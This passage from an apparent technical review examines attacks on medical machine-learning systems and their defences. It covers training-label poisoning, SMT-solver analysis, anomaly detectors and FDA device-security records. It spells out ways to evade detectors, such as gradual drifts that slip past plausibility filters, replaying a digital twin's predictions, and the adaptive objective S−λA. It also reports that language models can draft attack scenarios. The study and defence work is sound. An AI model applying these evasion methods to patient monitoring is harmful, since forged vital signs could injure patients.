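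The defence divides the readings into short windows of, for example, 100 measurements and sends each one with its label to a language model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Gemini). The researchers asked the model to act as an expert, reason step by step, decide whether the label fits the movement, and suggest a correct label if it doesn't. The prompt contains no examples, one example or a few, so the defence doesn't need a large trusted dataset, which a hospital that suspects poisoning may not have. An earlier version without examples was better at detecting false labels than at correcting them.

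Mithsara and colleagues count three kinds of error that remain after cleaning: false labels that the model misses, false labels that it replaces with another wrong one, and correct labels that it makes wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 windows have false labels. The model flags 90 of them, corrects 70 and gives the other 20 another wrong label. It also flags 45 correct windows and gives 15 of those a wrong label. The cleaned data then has 10 + 20 + 15 = 45 false labels, down from 100.

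The same error rates give a very different result when poisoning is rare. With 250 false labels in a million windows, about 75 would remain, perhaps too few for a backdoor. But the language model would also mislabel nearly 17,000 correct windows. Many classifiers could tolerate that many random errors, but they would have more trouble if the language model kept making the same mistake, such as relabelling slow walking as standing. Mithsara and colleagues prefer repairing data to discarding it because repair leaves more for training. But in this example, discarding every flagged window would remove only about 5% of the data and leave 25 false labels.

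## Formal analysis and tests of anomaly detectors

Cleaning protects a classifier while it learns. Once the classifier is in use, an anomaly detector can screen each new set of readings and flag those that look unlike normal data. The attacker then has to meet two conditions at once. If *D*(*x*′) = 1 means that the detector accepts the altered readings, and *S* is again the margin by which a wrong label wins, the attack succeeds only when

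*S*(*x*′) > 0 and *D*(*x*′) = 1.

The three-reading alarm shows how the second condition can block an attack. A fast heart rate tends to accompany low oxygen, so in standardised units the two readings usually add up to about 0. Suppose a detector flags any record whose sum is more than 0.75 away from 0. The patient with a heart rate of 1 and an oxygen level of −1.5 has a sum of −0.5 and passes. Without the detector, the attacker could silence the alarm by raising oxygen to 0, but that makes the sum 1, which the detector flags. The highest oxygen value that still passes is −0.25, which leaves the alarm's score at 0.5, so the alarm still sounds.

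The attacker therefore needs a second device. The attacker could raise oxygen to 0 and lower heart rate by 0.25, or raise oxygen to −0.25 and lower glucose by 1. The second option works because this detector does not check glucose. A detector can increase the number of devices an attacker needs only through the readings it compares.

### Turning the system into logic

*Formal Threat Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Control Systems*, by Haque, Rahman and Uluagac, presents SHChecker, a program that searches for readings that meet both conditions. It writes the classifier, the detector and the attacker's limits as logical constraints and passes them to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Such a solver either finds values that satisfy every constraint or proves that none exist. The attack algorithms in earlier sections can find such values but cannot prove that there are none.

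A decision tree converts directly, because each path to a leaf is a list of inequalities. Logistic regression and neural networks contain nonlinear functions, which the researchers replace with linear approximations.

The detector uses a clustering method, usually DBSCAN, which groups records that lie close together and treats isolated ones as outliers. For each patient state and each pair of readings, the researchers draw polygons around the clusters. Eight readings form 28 pairs, and a record passes only if every pair falls inside a polygon belonging to the state that the classifier reports. To express this test as logic, SHChecker draws a horizontal line to the right from each pair's point and counts the polygon edges it crosses. The point is inside if the count is odd.

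The detector uses the polygons for the reported state, so a forged record labelled "high blood pressure" must resemble real records with that label.

The last constraints specify which readings the attacker can reach, how many they may alter, and by what percentage of its true value each may change. The solver then searches for a successful alteration of one patient's record. If it proves that none exists, SHChecker lets the attacker alter one more reading and runs the solver again. The first number of altered readings that allows a successful attack is the minimum for that record.

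### What the solver found

Haque and colleagues first used the merged data from the HealthGuard project, which covers eight readings and six patient states. In their worked example, the attacker wants to make a patient with high cholesterol appear to have high blood pressure.

| Reading | True value | Altered to fool the tree | Altered to fool the tree and the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 122.9 | 122.9 | 120.3 |
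| Systolic pressure | 76.0 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| Diastolic pressure | 153.6 | 153.6 | 149.7 |
| Oxygen saturation | 93.2 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

With the detector in place, the attacker had to alter four readings instead of two, though none by more than 8%. (Systolic pressure can't be lower than diastolic, so the two rows have probably changed places.)

The researchers conclude that no attack on the tree alone could succeed by altering one reading, but they later report one-reading attacks on the same data even with the detector. The tree's printed rules support the later claim. None of its thresholds lies between 73.5 and 76.0, so the change in blood pressure can't have affected the label. Raising the oxygen reading past the threshold of 94.005 was enough to change the label.

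That threshold almost equals the researchers' lower limit of normal, 94%. Other thresholds in the tree, such as 100.51 and 130.495, are just as close to the upper limits for heart rate and glucose. The tree seems to have relearned the definitions behind the labels. Many attacks on these data would therefore exploit trust in the sensor, as in the 2020 simulation.

Haque and colleagues also list the minimum for three changes of state:

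| True state | Reported state | Readings the attacker must alter |
|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | Excessive sweating | Heart rate, breathing |
| Normal | High cholesterol | Heart rate, glucose, alcohol |
| High blood pressure | Abnormal oxygen level | Systolic and diastolic pressure, oxygen, breathing |

SHChecker treats every reading as if it came from a separate sensor. But a single cuff measures both systolic and diastolic blood pressure, so the last attack requires altering four readings but compromising only three devices.

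The difference matters more in the real data, which come from 32 patients under anaesthesia at an Australian hospital. To make a normal patient appear short of oxygen, the attacker had to alter at least 21 of the 26 readings. This fits the idea that readings taken together from one body constrain each other more than merged readings do. However, the readings came from two kinds of machine, a bedside monitor and an anaesthesia machine, so an attacker who controlled both could alter them all.

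Other attacks on these patients needed to change fewer readings. One changed eight readings by 2.1% to 9.9%, which added false alarms for low blood pressure and too much anaesthetic gas. Staff who believed these alarms might turn down the anaesthetic for a patient who needed it.

With the same detector, logistic regression allowed the most attacks and the neural network the fewest. This comparison is less reliable because the solver worked on approximations. Making the neural network linear lowered its F1 score on the anaesthesia data from 0.98 to 0.89, so the solver analysed a noticeably different model from the one a hospital would run.

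### What "no attack found" proves

The conversion is exact for a decision tree, so if the solver reports that no solution exists, no change to the permitted readings within the permitted limits can give that record that label and pass the polygon checks. This is much stronger evidence than a failed Carlini-Wagner or HopSkipJump attack, which may only mean that the search was poor.

The proof covers only one record, but Haque and colleagues describe the whole system as "2-resilient" for a given goal, meaning that an attacker who controls two readings can't achieve it. To prove that, they would have to let the true readings vary too and show that no possible patient is vulnerable. For logistic regression and neural networks, the proof applies only to the linear version.

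SHChecker's analysis also covers only a single moment. The percentage limit substitutes for a check on sudden changes, but an attacker could change a reading gradually, keeping each forged value close to the last. SHChecker can't analyse detectors that track readings over time, so it can't show whether one would detect this gradual change.

Even a valid proof of resilience may reflect the detector's strictness more than the patient's safety, since a detector that rejected every record would be perfectly resilient but useless. In the pairwise version that SHChecker analyses, DBSCAN left out 17.8% of the HealthGuard records and 12.4% of the anaesthesia records as outliers. The researchers don't suggest that these were attacks, so a hospital using the detector could expect false alarms at roughly those rates.

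Conversely, a detector that considers all the readings together might catch an attack that passes a comparison of pairs of readings. Haque and colleagues tested this and list at least 97% of the attacks as successful, but their discussion could mean that the fuller detector caught them.

The solver's speed limits both developers and attackers. Analysing 30 readings took just over five minutes, which is acceptable for a developer testing a design, but an attacker would need the patient's condition to stay fairly stable while the solver ran. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, and a search that times out is inconclusive.

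### HealthGuard

Newaz and colleagues designed HealthGuard, a 2019 detector, around the links between body functions. If an ECG suddenly shows a falling heart rate while the pulse oximeter and EEG remain normal, the ECG may be reporting false data. A classifier decides whether each minute's readings from the eight devices are benign or malicious, and a final module alerts the staff. The benign states include heart attack and stroke, so that the detector doesn't classify an emergency as an attack.

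The researchers tested it on 17,000 benign records and 3,000 simulated attacks of three kinds: false data injection, a malicious app that prevents a device from sleeping, and an attack that makes a device unavailable. The main results were 91% accuracy with a neural network and an F1 score of 90% with a decision tree. With only four devices, the neural network's accuracy fell to 81%, presumably because it had fewer readings to compare.

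These scores combine all three kinds of attack. A missing device is probably much easier to detect than a believable false reading, so 91% could overstate how well HealthGuard detects false data. It's also unclear whether the training data included attack records. If it did, the test measured how well the models detect attacks like those they were trained on.

Newaz and colleagues assume that the data collected from the system are not compromised. Taken literally, this would rule out the false data injection they simulate, so they probably mean either that no attacker on the server alters the data after collection or that the training data are not poisoned. Either way, the simulated attacker chose values at random times without trying to evade the detector.

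### Training on the patients whom attacks affect least

*ROAST* starts from the observation that patients differ. If one patient's glucose is often high, a forged high reading looks normal for that patient. A detector trained on everyone learns a broad idea of "normal" and may miss the forgery. The researchers therefore train it on a selected group, in four steps:

1. They simulate an attack on every patient and score its impact at each moment as *w*(*x*′ − *x*)², where *x* is the true reading, *x*′ is the forged one and *w* is a weight for that vital sign.
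2. They compare the patients' scores over time and divide the patients into two clusters.
3. They call the cluster with the lower median score "less vulnerable".
4. They train the detector on normal records from that cluster, together with attack samples made from the same patients.

The score measures how far the attack moved the reading rather than the model's prediction, so a patient whose prediction changes after a tiny forgery would count as less vulnerable. In the glucose data, at least two of the three selected patients also had low attack success rates, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

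The tests used models that predict glucose, death and sepsis, and in each the attacker altered one vital sign. The glucose test built on the earlier attack on an insulin system. The main comparison used three detectors: *k*-nearest neighbours, which compares a record with the most similar training records; a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data; and MAD-GAN, a neural network that tracks several signals over time.

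Training on the less vulnerable group raised recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches, by an average of 16.2% in the black-box tests and 3.93% in the white-box tests, compared with training on normal data from all patients. These are relative gains, not percentage points. Training on this group also gave better recall than training on a random group of the same size or on all patients with attack samples, although for MAD-GAN it only matched training on all patients. Selecting the less vulnerable patients therefore seems to help some detectors beyond the effect of the attack samples.

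Most of the black-box average comes from one result, an 89.8% rise in recall for the support vector machine on the mortality data. If the nine combinations of detector and data count equally, the average gain for the other eight is about 7%. The 89.8% rise also came from an unusually easy setting, in which the attacker forged pacemaker rates of 150 to 200 beats a minute although the highest rate in the data was 130. A rule that flagged anything above 130 would have caught every forgery with no false alarms on those data.

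The white-box average has a different problem because nearly all of it comes from *k*-nearest neighbours. That detector's recall rose by 9.9%, but its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 60% to 39%. The support vector machine gained 1.88% in recall with almost no change in precision, and MAD-GAN didn't change.

The settings make it hard to tell how the detectors would perform in a hospital. The researchers set the first two detectors to treat about half of their training data as anomalous. This suits a training set that is half attack samples, but they kept the setting for the comparison detectors, which were trained only on normal records. Those detectors would flag roughly half of their own normal training data, so preserving their precision is a weak test.

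*ROAST* also reduced the training time for the other two detectors by an average of 88.3%, not counting the attack simulation. For the 12 glucose patients, the simulation took about five hours in total, while the selection saved 7 to 22 minutes each time the researchers trained a detector. The selection would therefore save time overall only after many rounds of training.

The attacker in these tests does not know that the detector exists. "White-box" here means that the attacker knows the prediction model, so neither average measures resistance to someone trying to both fool the model and evade the detector.

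### Plausibility limits and models of one patient

Hasan and colleagues built DSTAN-Med, a neural network that examines six signals over 15 time steps. One part compares the signals with each other, and another compares each time step with the others. They trained it on recordings with forged spikes, stuck values, drifts and offsets. The table gives the results for the smallest forgeries. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and the last column shows the best of four other detectors.

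| Recordings | Sensitivity | Precision | Best other sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care vital signs | 73.3% | 87.6% | 65.6% |
| Intensive-care waveforms | 72.5% | 86.8% | 64.2% |
| Wearable sensors | 68.2% | 84.4% | 60.8% |

On wearable data, DSTAN-Med missed nearly a third of the smallest forgeries. The 15 volunteers were healthy, but stress and amusement changed their signals enough to hide small alterations. Missing these may not be disastrous, since a typical spike at this level is only half the signal's usual standard deviation. The researchers didn't test whether such a change would affect a classifier or a treatment. They also chose the forged values at random instead of computing them.

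After the network raises an alarm, a plausibility filter cancels it if every reading lies within a set range and no reading has changed too quickly since the previous step. (The abstract describes the filter the other way round.) For oxygen saturation, the range is 50% to 100% and the largest permitted change is one point per step. At 25 steps a second, an attacker could raise the reading from 85% to 97% in half a second without breaking either limit. If the other signals also stayed within their limits, the filter would cancel the alarm even though the network had correctly detected the attack.

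Hasan and colleagues argue that an attacker would need detailed, up-to-date knowledge of the patient to deceive the staff while staying within these limits. But an attacker who intercepts the signal sees the current readings and can start from them. The researchers also report that adding the filter raised precision and barely changed sensitivity, which was 88.6% with the filter and 88.4% without it in one test. A filter that only cancels alarms can't raise sensitivity, so the small increase must come from something else, such as differences between training runs. It is also surprising that sensitivity didn't fall, because the slowest forged drifts should often satisfy both limits.

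Alkhammash, Ghaleb and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT*, modelled one patient instead of using the same limits for everyone. Their "digital twin" is a neural network trained on that person's clean recordings to predict each sensor's next value. A second network detects patterns in the differences between predictions and readings, such as a slow drift or two sensors whose readings no longer match. The system had an F1 score of 94.3% and a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. Isolation Forest, a general-purpose detector, had a false-alarm rate of 35.1% on the same data.

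The method worked on data from one monitored person, which doesn't establish that it works for most patients. The result also can't be compared directly with DSTAN-Med's 68.2%, which is a different measure on different people and forgeries.

### False alarms and patients whose normal is abnormal

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms for each real one. If a detector makes one decision a minute and wrongly flags 3.6% of normal readings, it will raise about 52 false alarms per patient per day. If one reading in 1,000 were forged and the detector caught every forgery, there would still be about 36 false alarms for each real one. Tests can miss this problem when attacks make up a large share of the test set.

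Some patients would get more alarms than others. In the glucose data that *ROAST* used, one patient's level often exceeded 130 mg/dl without any attack. A detector trained on all 12 patients missed many forged readings for this person. A detector trained on three patients with steadier glucose might catch more of the forged readings, but it might also flag the person's genuine high readings.

For the more vulnerable patients, *ROAST* reports recall but no separate false-alarm rate, so it covers only half of this trade-off. Average recall for these patients rose from 0.65 to 0.71, so leaving them out of training didn't make attacks on them harder to detect. However, the researchers attribute a 5% fall in the precision of *k*-nearest neighbours on the glucose data to false alarms on normal readings from patients outside the training group.

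In the system they describe, only readings that the detector accepts go straight to the prediction model. After an alarm, the patient may review the reading or the device may repeat it. A false alarm could therefore delay the response to a genuine high glucose level, and patients whose glucose is most often dangerous are the most likely to face that delay. An attacker could also set off false alarms deliberately to cause disruption.

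A patient-specific model avoids comparing a sick person with healthier ones. However, it needs a clean baseline, and a new illness, like an attack, will shift readings away from that baseline. If sepsis raises a patient's heart rate and temperature overnight, the detector has to recognise the change as real even though that patient's earlier data contain nothing like it.

### Adversarial training

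Developers can also make the classifier itself harder to fool. In adversarial training, they repeatedly attack the model while it learns and teach it to give the original label anyway. Formally, they choose the parameters that minimise

the average over training records of [the largest loss the attacker can cause within the budget].

*ROAST* adds attack samples to the detector's training data and leaves the prediction model unchanged. The researchers prefer a detector partly because adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on normal data. Hasan and colleagues mention adversarial training as a possible next step for DSTAN-Med. Neither paper measures how adversarial training would affect a classifier of vital signs.

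The three-reading alarm suggests where adversarial training would fail. Raising the patient's oxygen reading by 1.5 produces a record with a fast heart rate and average oxygen and glucose. Someone who has just climbed the stairs might produce the same readings. No training method can separate two identical records, so an alarm that catches the attack would also sound for that person. Adversarial training can help when the altered readings still contain evidence of the true condition, for example when the attacker can change oxygen only slightly or can't change the ECG at all.

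It therefore suits ECG traces better than single numbers. The cardiologists in the earlier ECG experiment could still diagnose the altered traces correctly. A classifier could in principle learn to do the same, though the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy the classifier would lose on normal traces.

### Attackers who know of the detector

An adaptive attacker includes the detector in the calculation. If *A*(*x*′) is the detector's anomaly score, the attacker can look for readings that maximise

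*S*(*x*′) − λ*A*(*x*′),

where λ sets the importance of looking normal. With λ = 0, this is an ordinary attack on the classifier. The attacker raises λ until the readings pass the detector, or until they no longer change the label. For detectors built from neural networks, the gradient of *A* is available to anyone with the parameters.

The five works differ widely in how much of this their attackers do:

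| Work | What the attacker knows about the detector | How the attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Newaz and colleagues | Nothing stated | Not at all |
| Haque and colleagues | All its rules | Searches for readings that pass the classifier and detector together |
| *ROAST* | Nothing, not even that it exists | Not at all |
| Hasan and colleagues | Roughly which values are plausible | Not at all; forged values follow fixed patterns |
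| Alkhammash and colleagues | In one of five attacks, the digital twin | Keeps readings close to the twin's predictions |

Only SHChecker considers an attacker who targets the whole decision, and it handles only static, cluster-based detectors. *ROAST* acknowledges that an attacker who knew of its detector might reduce the detector's recall. Hasan and colleagues likewise leave an attacker with full knowledge of DSTAN-Med for future work. The recall figures for these two detectors are therefore best read as upper estimates of how they would perform against a capable insider.

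The test by Alkhammash and colleagues is partly adaptive. The attacker has a copy of the digital twin and adds a constant offset to its prediction for each sensor, but makes no attempt to fool the second network, which can look for the trace the offset leaves. Someone who wanted to hide a patient's decline might not need an offset and could send the twin's own predictions, perhaps with a little noise so that the match wasn't suspiciously good. Alkhammash and colleagues accept that a fully informed attacker could in theory be undetectable, but consider this a complete compromise of the system and beyond practical attackers. A measurement from a device outside the attacker's control could still reveal the deception if someone compared it with the forged readings.

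## Evidence from real medical devices

The experiments assume that an attacker can already alter a reading, an image or a training record. Whether anyone could get that access to a product on sale depends on what the product connects to and what precautions its manufacturer took. Most of the evidence comes from manufacturers' documents, lists of known weaknesses and reports of device failures, and little comes from attacks on the products themselves.

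### Two reviews of authorised products

By October 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 521 medical devices that use machine learning. Elnawawy and colleagues, who also attacked a glucose model, reviewed 20 of these devices from 13 medical specialities. Half were programs that customers install on their own phones or computers, and half came with their own hardware.

For each product, the researchers worked out which type of model it used, mainly from the summary the manufacturer filed with the FDA. They then looked for published attacks on that type of model and searched databases for known weaknesses in the sensors, computers and radio links that could feed it data.

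One of the products detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers found no known weakness in the camera, but it came with a computer running Windows 7, which has known weaknesses. The vendor chose not to fix one of these because it assumed most users would move to Windows 10. The manufacturer of the detection program had assessed the security of its own software but not of the camera that supplies the images.

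Attackers can exploit some of the weaknesses only within range of Bluetooth or an infrared light. They can exploit others over the internet, and these are harder to block because many of the products need an internet connection.

In a later review, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) judged 11 of 15 products vulnerable to false data injection. The possible consequences ranged from loss of vision to death.

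Neither team attacked the products. Elnawawy and colleagues warn that a published attack on a type of model identifies a possible risk but doesn't show that a particular product is vulnerable.

The figure of 11 seems to depend on which weaknesses other people had already published, since it matches the number of products for which the reviewers list a known weakness in connected equipment or software. For two diabetes apps, that weakness was in the Android operating system, and by this standard almost any Android app would count as open to attack. For the other four products, the reviewers list only a general connection, such as Bluetooth or the internet. One of these four is a glucose app that uses Bluetooth, which the attacker also exploits in the 2024 glucose scenario, so it isn't clearly safer than the 11.

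The reviewers also had to guess which models some of the products use. Twelve products appear in both reviews, and the reviews sometimes list different models for the same product, even though several researchers worked on both.

| Product | Model in the 2024 review | Model in the 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes management app | Convolutional neural network | Gradient-boosted decision trees (a guess) |
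| Glucose monitoring app | Simple neural network | LSTM (a guess) |
| Brain injury test | Convolutional and recurrent neural networks | Logistic regression |

The disagreement over the first product matters most because gradient attacks work on neural networks but not on decision trees. An attacker relying on the same public documents would face the same uncertainty.

The documents still help an attacker in other ways, because they usually describe what data a product takes in and what it reports, which covers much of the system architecture and the output labels. An outsider could therefore plausibly know which features to forge, as the black-box experiments assume. Neither review suggests that an outsider could get a product's parameters.

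In the most dangerous version of the glucose attack, a machine-learning forecast sets the insulin dose and nobody checks it. This version also had no exact counterpart among automated insulin systems. According to Mitra and colleagues, the systems on the market in 2025 did not use machine learning, although the researchers expect some to adopt it soon. A forged reading could still mislead a conventional dosing algorithm, which depends on the same sensor. Five of the seven systems the researchers list include parts designed to work with other manufacturers' equipment.

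### What manufacturers report about security

When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, the FDA publishes a summary of the application. Using data up to April 2025, Mitra and colleagues checked the summaries of products that use machine learning. For over 65% of the products, the manufacturer either gave no information about a security assessment or used a method that the researchers considered inadequate. No summary mentioned a security assessment until 2014.

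The figure had been over 80% in the 2024 review. Part of the fall may be a real improvement, since Mitra and colleagues found that recent summaries mention security more often. But the figure measures what manufacturers disclose in these short public summaries. A manufacturer may have assessed a product without describing the work there, so the share of products that nobody assessed could be lower.

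According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, manufacturers reported no safety assessment results for 496 products, or 71.8% of those examined. Safety assessments cover ordinary failures, so a manufacturer could complete one without considering attacks.

A manufacturer that does assess security may still examine each part in isolation. Elnawawy and colleagues give the example of someone who can read the commands sent to an insulin pump but can't change them. This looks like a minor loss of privacy by itself, but if the same person can also forge glucose readings, knowing the recent doses helps them choose values that will mislead the model.

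The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard system for rating the severity of software weaknesses, has a similar problem. It would give an outage of a glucose system the same rating as a similar outage of a web application, although only the first could injure someone. FDA guidance from before the 2024 review concentrated on communication between devices and computer networks. It did little to address electromagnetic interference, which can affect a glucose meter with no network connection.

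### Counting known weaknesses

Several organisations keep public records of security weaknesses, including many in medical products. Health-ISAC's *2023 State of Cybersecurity for Medical Devices and Healthcare Systems* (2023) counted 993 weaknesses in 966 products, 59% more than in 2022. Health-ISAC, through which healthcare bodies share information about security threats, produced the report with two security companies.

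The products came from 117 vendors. They included ordinary healthcare software as well as devices, and health IT applications accounted for 741 of the 993 weaknesses, according to Mitra and colleagues. Working exploits had been published for 160 of the 993.

The average is about one weakness per product, but some products may have none. Health-ISAC analysed public disclosures, so a product that nobody had examined would look secure. The increase since 2022 may reflect more searching rather than less secure products.

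Mitra and colleagues also describe an earlier search of US government alerts from 1999 to 2018, which found 140 records related to medical devices. The most common problems included poor password handling, weak access controls and programming errors that let data overflow in memory. These problems also occur in other software and don't depend on machine learning.

Some of the weaknesses in these totals only expose private data, and others only stop a device from working, so none of the totals shows how many would let an attacker alter a reading. Exposed data can help an attacker plan a forgery, as with the insulin pump, but the attacker still needs a separate way to insert the forged data.

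### Drafting attack scenarios with a language model

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool meant to identify the weaknesses that matter for false data injection and help manufacturers find problems at the design stage. The researchers tested it on five authorised products: an insulin-dose app, a bone-density program, the eye-disease program, an embryo-scoring program and a camera system that measures pulse and breathing.

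The tool searches a product's documents for the technologies it uses, such as Wi-Fi or a particular operating system. For each technology, it retrieves up to ten recent entries from a public database of weaknesses. A language model selects the weaknesses that could let someone alter the data that reaches the product's model. For each of these, a language model drafts a short outline of how an attack might proceed and how it would affect the patient.

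The tool found all 30 technologies named in the documents, but the documents may not fully describe the product because manufacturers keep many technical details confidential.

It retrieved 165 weaknesses and selected 57 as relevant. The researchers checked the 57 by hand and confirmed 36, a precision of 63.2%. By this count, only about a fifth of the retrieved weaknesses would help an attacker forge data, so the large totals in the public records are a poor measure of that risk. Fourteen of the 36 had no fix yet.

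Hallajiyan and colleagues also checked 22 of the 108 weaknesses that the tool had rejected, and found none relevant. With a sample this small, as many as 12 of the 108 could plausibly be relevant. The tool examined only the ten most recent entries for each technology, although an unpatched device may well have older weaknesses.

The reported accuracy of the attack scenarios is 95.3%. Two other language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the scenarios, and a scenario counted as correct only if both accepted every step.

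| Product | Weaknesses selected by the tool | Confirmed by hand | Scenarios accepted by both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin-dose app | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| Bone-density program | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| Eye-disease program | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| Embryo-scoring program | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Camera for pulse and breathing | 17 | 8 | 100% |

The 95.3% is the average of the last column, so the embryo program's single scenario counts as much as the eye program's 17 combined. The judges accepted 32 of the 36 scenarios, which is 89% if each scenario counts equally.

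The researchers had also removed the 21 irrelevant weaknesses before this test. If the tool had drafted a scenario for all 57 weaknesses it selected, only 32 scenarios (56%) would have both started from a relevant weakness and satisfied the judges. The tool's accuracy is therefore likely to be much lower than 95% when no expert checks its selections.

The judges assessed whether each step fitted the product's description, the known weakness and the aim of injecting false data. They couldn't determine whether the attack would work, and nobody tried it on a device. People evaluated only five scenarios, one for each product, to choose among three language models. GPT-4o did best, with 96.2% of its steps judged correct. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend a final human review.

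The experiment also provides some evidence that AI tools make attacks faster to prepare. The researchers estimated that a person would need five and a half hours to analyse the eye-disease program, while the tool took about three minutes. An attacker could save much of that time too, because the documents and the database are public.

However, the outlines deliberately contain no working code. The attacker would still have to write it, reach the right network or patient, and find readings that fool the model. The result suggests that planning has become easier, but not how much less effort a complete attack would take. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might do more of the remaining work.

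### Disturbing the sensor

An attacker can also alter a reading without breaking into any software. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) lists electromagnetic fields, light and sound as ways to make a sensor produce false measurements. It adds that under specific conditions such a signal can make a device run the attacker's code.

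Encrypting the radio link doesn't prevent this, because the reading is already false when the device encrypts it. Shielding and better filters would help, but they add cost, weight and power consumption, which are serious drawbacks for something a patient wears all day.

The danger of such interference depends on how precisely the attacker can control it. Elnawawy and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which radiation from mobile phones made home glucose monitors less accurate. This shows that interference can affect a meter, but not that an attacker can choose the reading. Random errors might be enough for an untargeted attack, but to cause an insulin overdose, the attacker has to push the reading upward and keep it there.

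The evidence cited for the camera that measures pulse and breathing is a 2021 study that used invisible infrared light against the cameras of self-driving vehicles. A medical camera may well respond to infrared light in the same way. However, imitating a steady pulse of 70 beats per minute requires the right small changes in colour or movement over time, which is a different task from hiding an object on a road or making a false one appear.

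The ECG experiment aimed for a chosen diagnosis, but only with simulated interference. Deb and colleagues' figure of 1.5 metres for implanted heart devices doesn't show that an attacker could produce a chosen diagnosis at that distance. Together, these results make physical interference a credible way to cause errors. A targeted attack on a complete product would be harder, and none of these studies demonstrates one.

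The person wearing the sensor has the easiest access to it. Ngabonziza and colleagues point out that when a system monitors a condition that depends on behaviour, such as addiction or obesity, patients may have a reason to falsify their own data. They don't need special equipment if they can give the sensor to someone else.

### What adverse event reports can show

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Mitra and colleagues found over 1,460 such reports from 2015 to 2024 for products that use machine learning. About 92% concerned malfunctions and 7.8% injuries.

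They also cite an earlier study in which problems with acquiring data accounted for over 80% of events (218 of 266). The study gives little support to their concern about false data injection, because only 15 of those 218 events involved data that contained errors. In the other 203, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical and similar failures, and most of these events involved one model of mammography machine.

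Reports of wrong data rarely show why the data were wrong. In a 2019 case that Mitra and colleagues describe, a heart monitor missed an abnormal rhythm because of a Bluetooth problem. In another case, from 2024, an AI algorithm marked an episode of atrial fibrillation as false. Ordinary faults can produce the same results as an attack meant to suppress an alarm.

User error is another common explanation. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a glucose monitoring system with 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions. Many of these were actually user mistakes. In one case, the user had inserted an expired cartridge of test strips.

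To confirm an attack, investigators would need to compare what the sensor measured with what the model received, and then find out who or what caused the difference. Adverse event reports seldom contain that information, so a real attack could be recorded as "malfunction" or "user error". The database therefore can't rule attacks out either.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to how dangerous a product is. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found 489 events involving 36 products, or 5.2% of those it examined. The remaining products may be safer, but they may also have fewer users, or users who are less likely to notice a wrong result. A mammography machine stopping mid-scan is much easier to notice than a program missing a tumour.

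### Recalls

Recalls are better evidence of a security problem than adverse events are, because the manufacturer or the FDA has to state a reason for the recall. In a recall, the manufacturer may remove the product from use or correct it, for example with new software.

Mitra and colleagues describe two security recalls of insulin pumps. One concerned a possible weakness in the pumps' remote controllers and affected over 90,000 users. The FDA put this recall in the highest risk class. The other covered more than 64,000 pumps because of the risk that someone nearby could connect wirelessly, change the settings and control insulin delivery.

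These recalls show that manufacturers and regulators took the risk of unauthorised access seriously enough to act. However, both recalls concern commands to the pump, whereas the experiments concern the readings that a model receives.

Most recalls of products that use machine learning have causes other than attacks. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 products authorised up to August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

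The most frequently reported problems with the recalled products involved how people used them (12 products), the software (11) and the output (10). None of the 20 broad categories in the study's main table is specifically for attacks, so an attack would probably appear as a software or output problem.

Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. Hardware adds parts that can fail, including sensors, batteries and cables, so the higher rate doesn't mean that hardware makes a product easier to attack.

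Some recalls involve false data in the part of the system where an attacker might insert it. Mitra and colleagues list a phone app that could record the same glucose reading twice, a fault that affected 126,271 units, and a heart monitoring kit that could send inaccurate data because nobody had validated the link between its phone software and its monitors. Neither case involved an attacker, but both show that false readings can pass from a device to the software that interprets them, and that the system may have no check to stop them.

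### The search for a real attack

In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a glucose management system. They write that security breaches had occurred in other devices, such as pacemakers, but the news story they cite reports a recall of 500,000 pacemakers because of a hacking risk, which is not evidence that anyone had hacked one.

Hallajiyan and colleagues write that the literature documents "numerous real-world attacks", such as the interception of Bluetooth data from a glucose meter, but they don't describe a case in which this happened to a patient. Security researchers sometimes call an attack "real-world" when it works on real equipment in a laboratory. Such a demonstration is important evidence, but it differs from a documented attack on a patient.

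*Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, cites the health department's finding that attacks on hospitals had not commonly exploited weaknesses in medical devices. The department still considers the devices a concern because an intruder who gets into one may be able to reach others on the same network.

None of these works confirms a case in which someone altered a medical model's input while the model was being used to treat a patient. This is better evidence against large, disruptive attacks than against covert ones. Staff would notice false alarms across a whole ward and probably report them, but if an attacker hid one patient's low oxygen level, the only visible result might be that the patient, who was already ill, got worse.

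Attackers' motives may also explain the lack of cases. Extortionists can already use ransomware, and anyone altering a model's input for insurance fraud would try to hide it.

### What US regulators ask for

US legislation passed in December 2022 requires manufacturers to give the FDA their plans to monitor, identify and address a new device's security weaknesses before they sell it, according to GAO. The requirement took effect in March 2023 and does not apply to older devices.

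This exception covers much of the equipment that researchers have examined. Of the 15 products in Mitra and colleagues' review, 14 were authorised in 2022 or earlier. Hospitals and patients may keep using such products for years, and medical devices typically don't get routine security updates.

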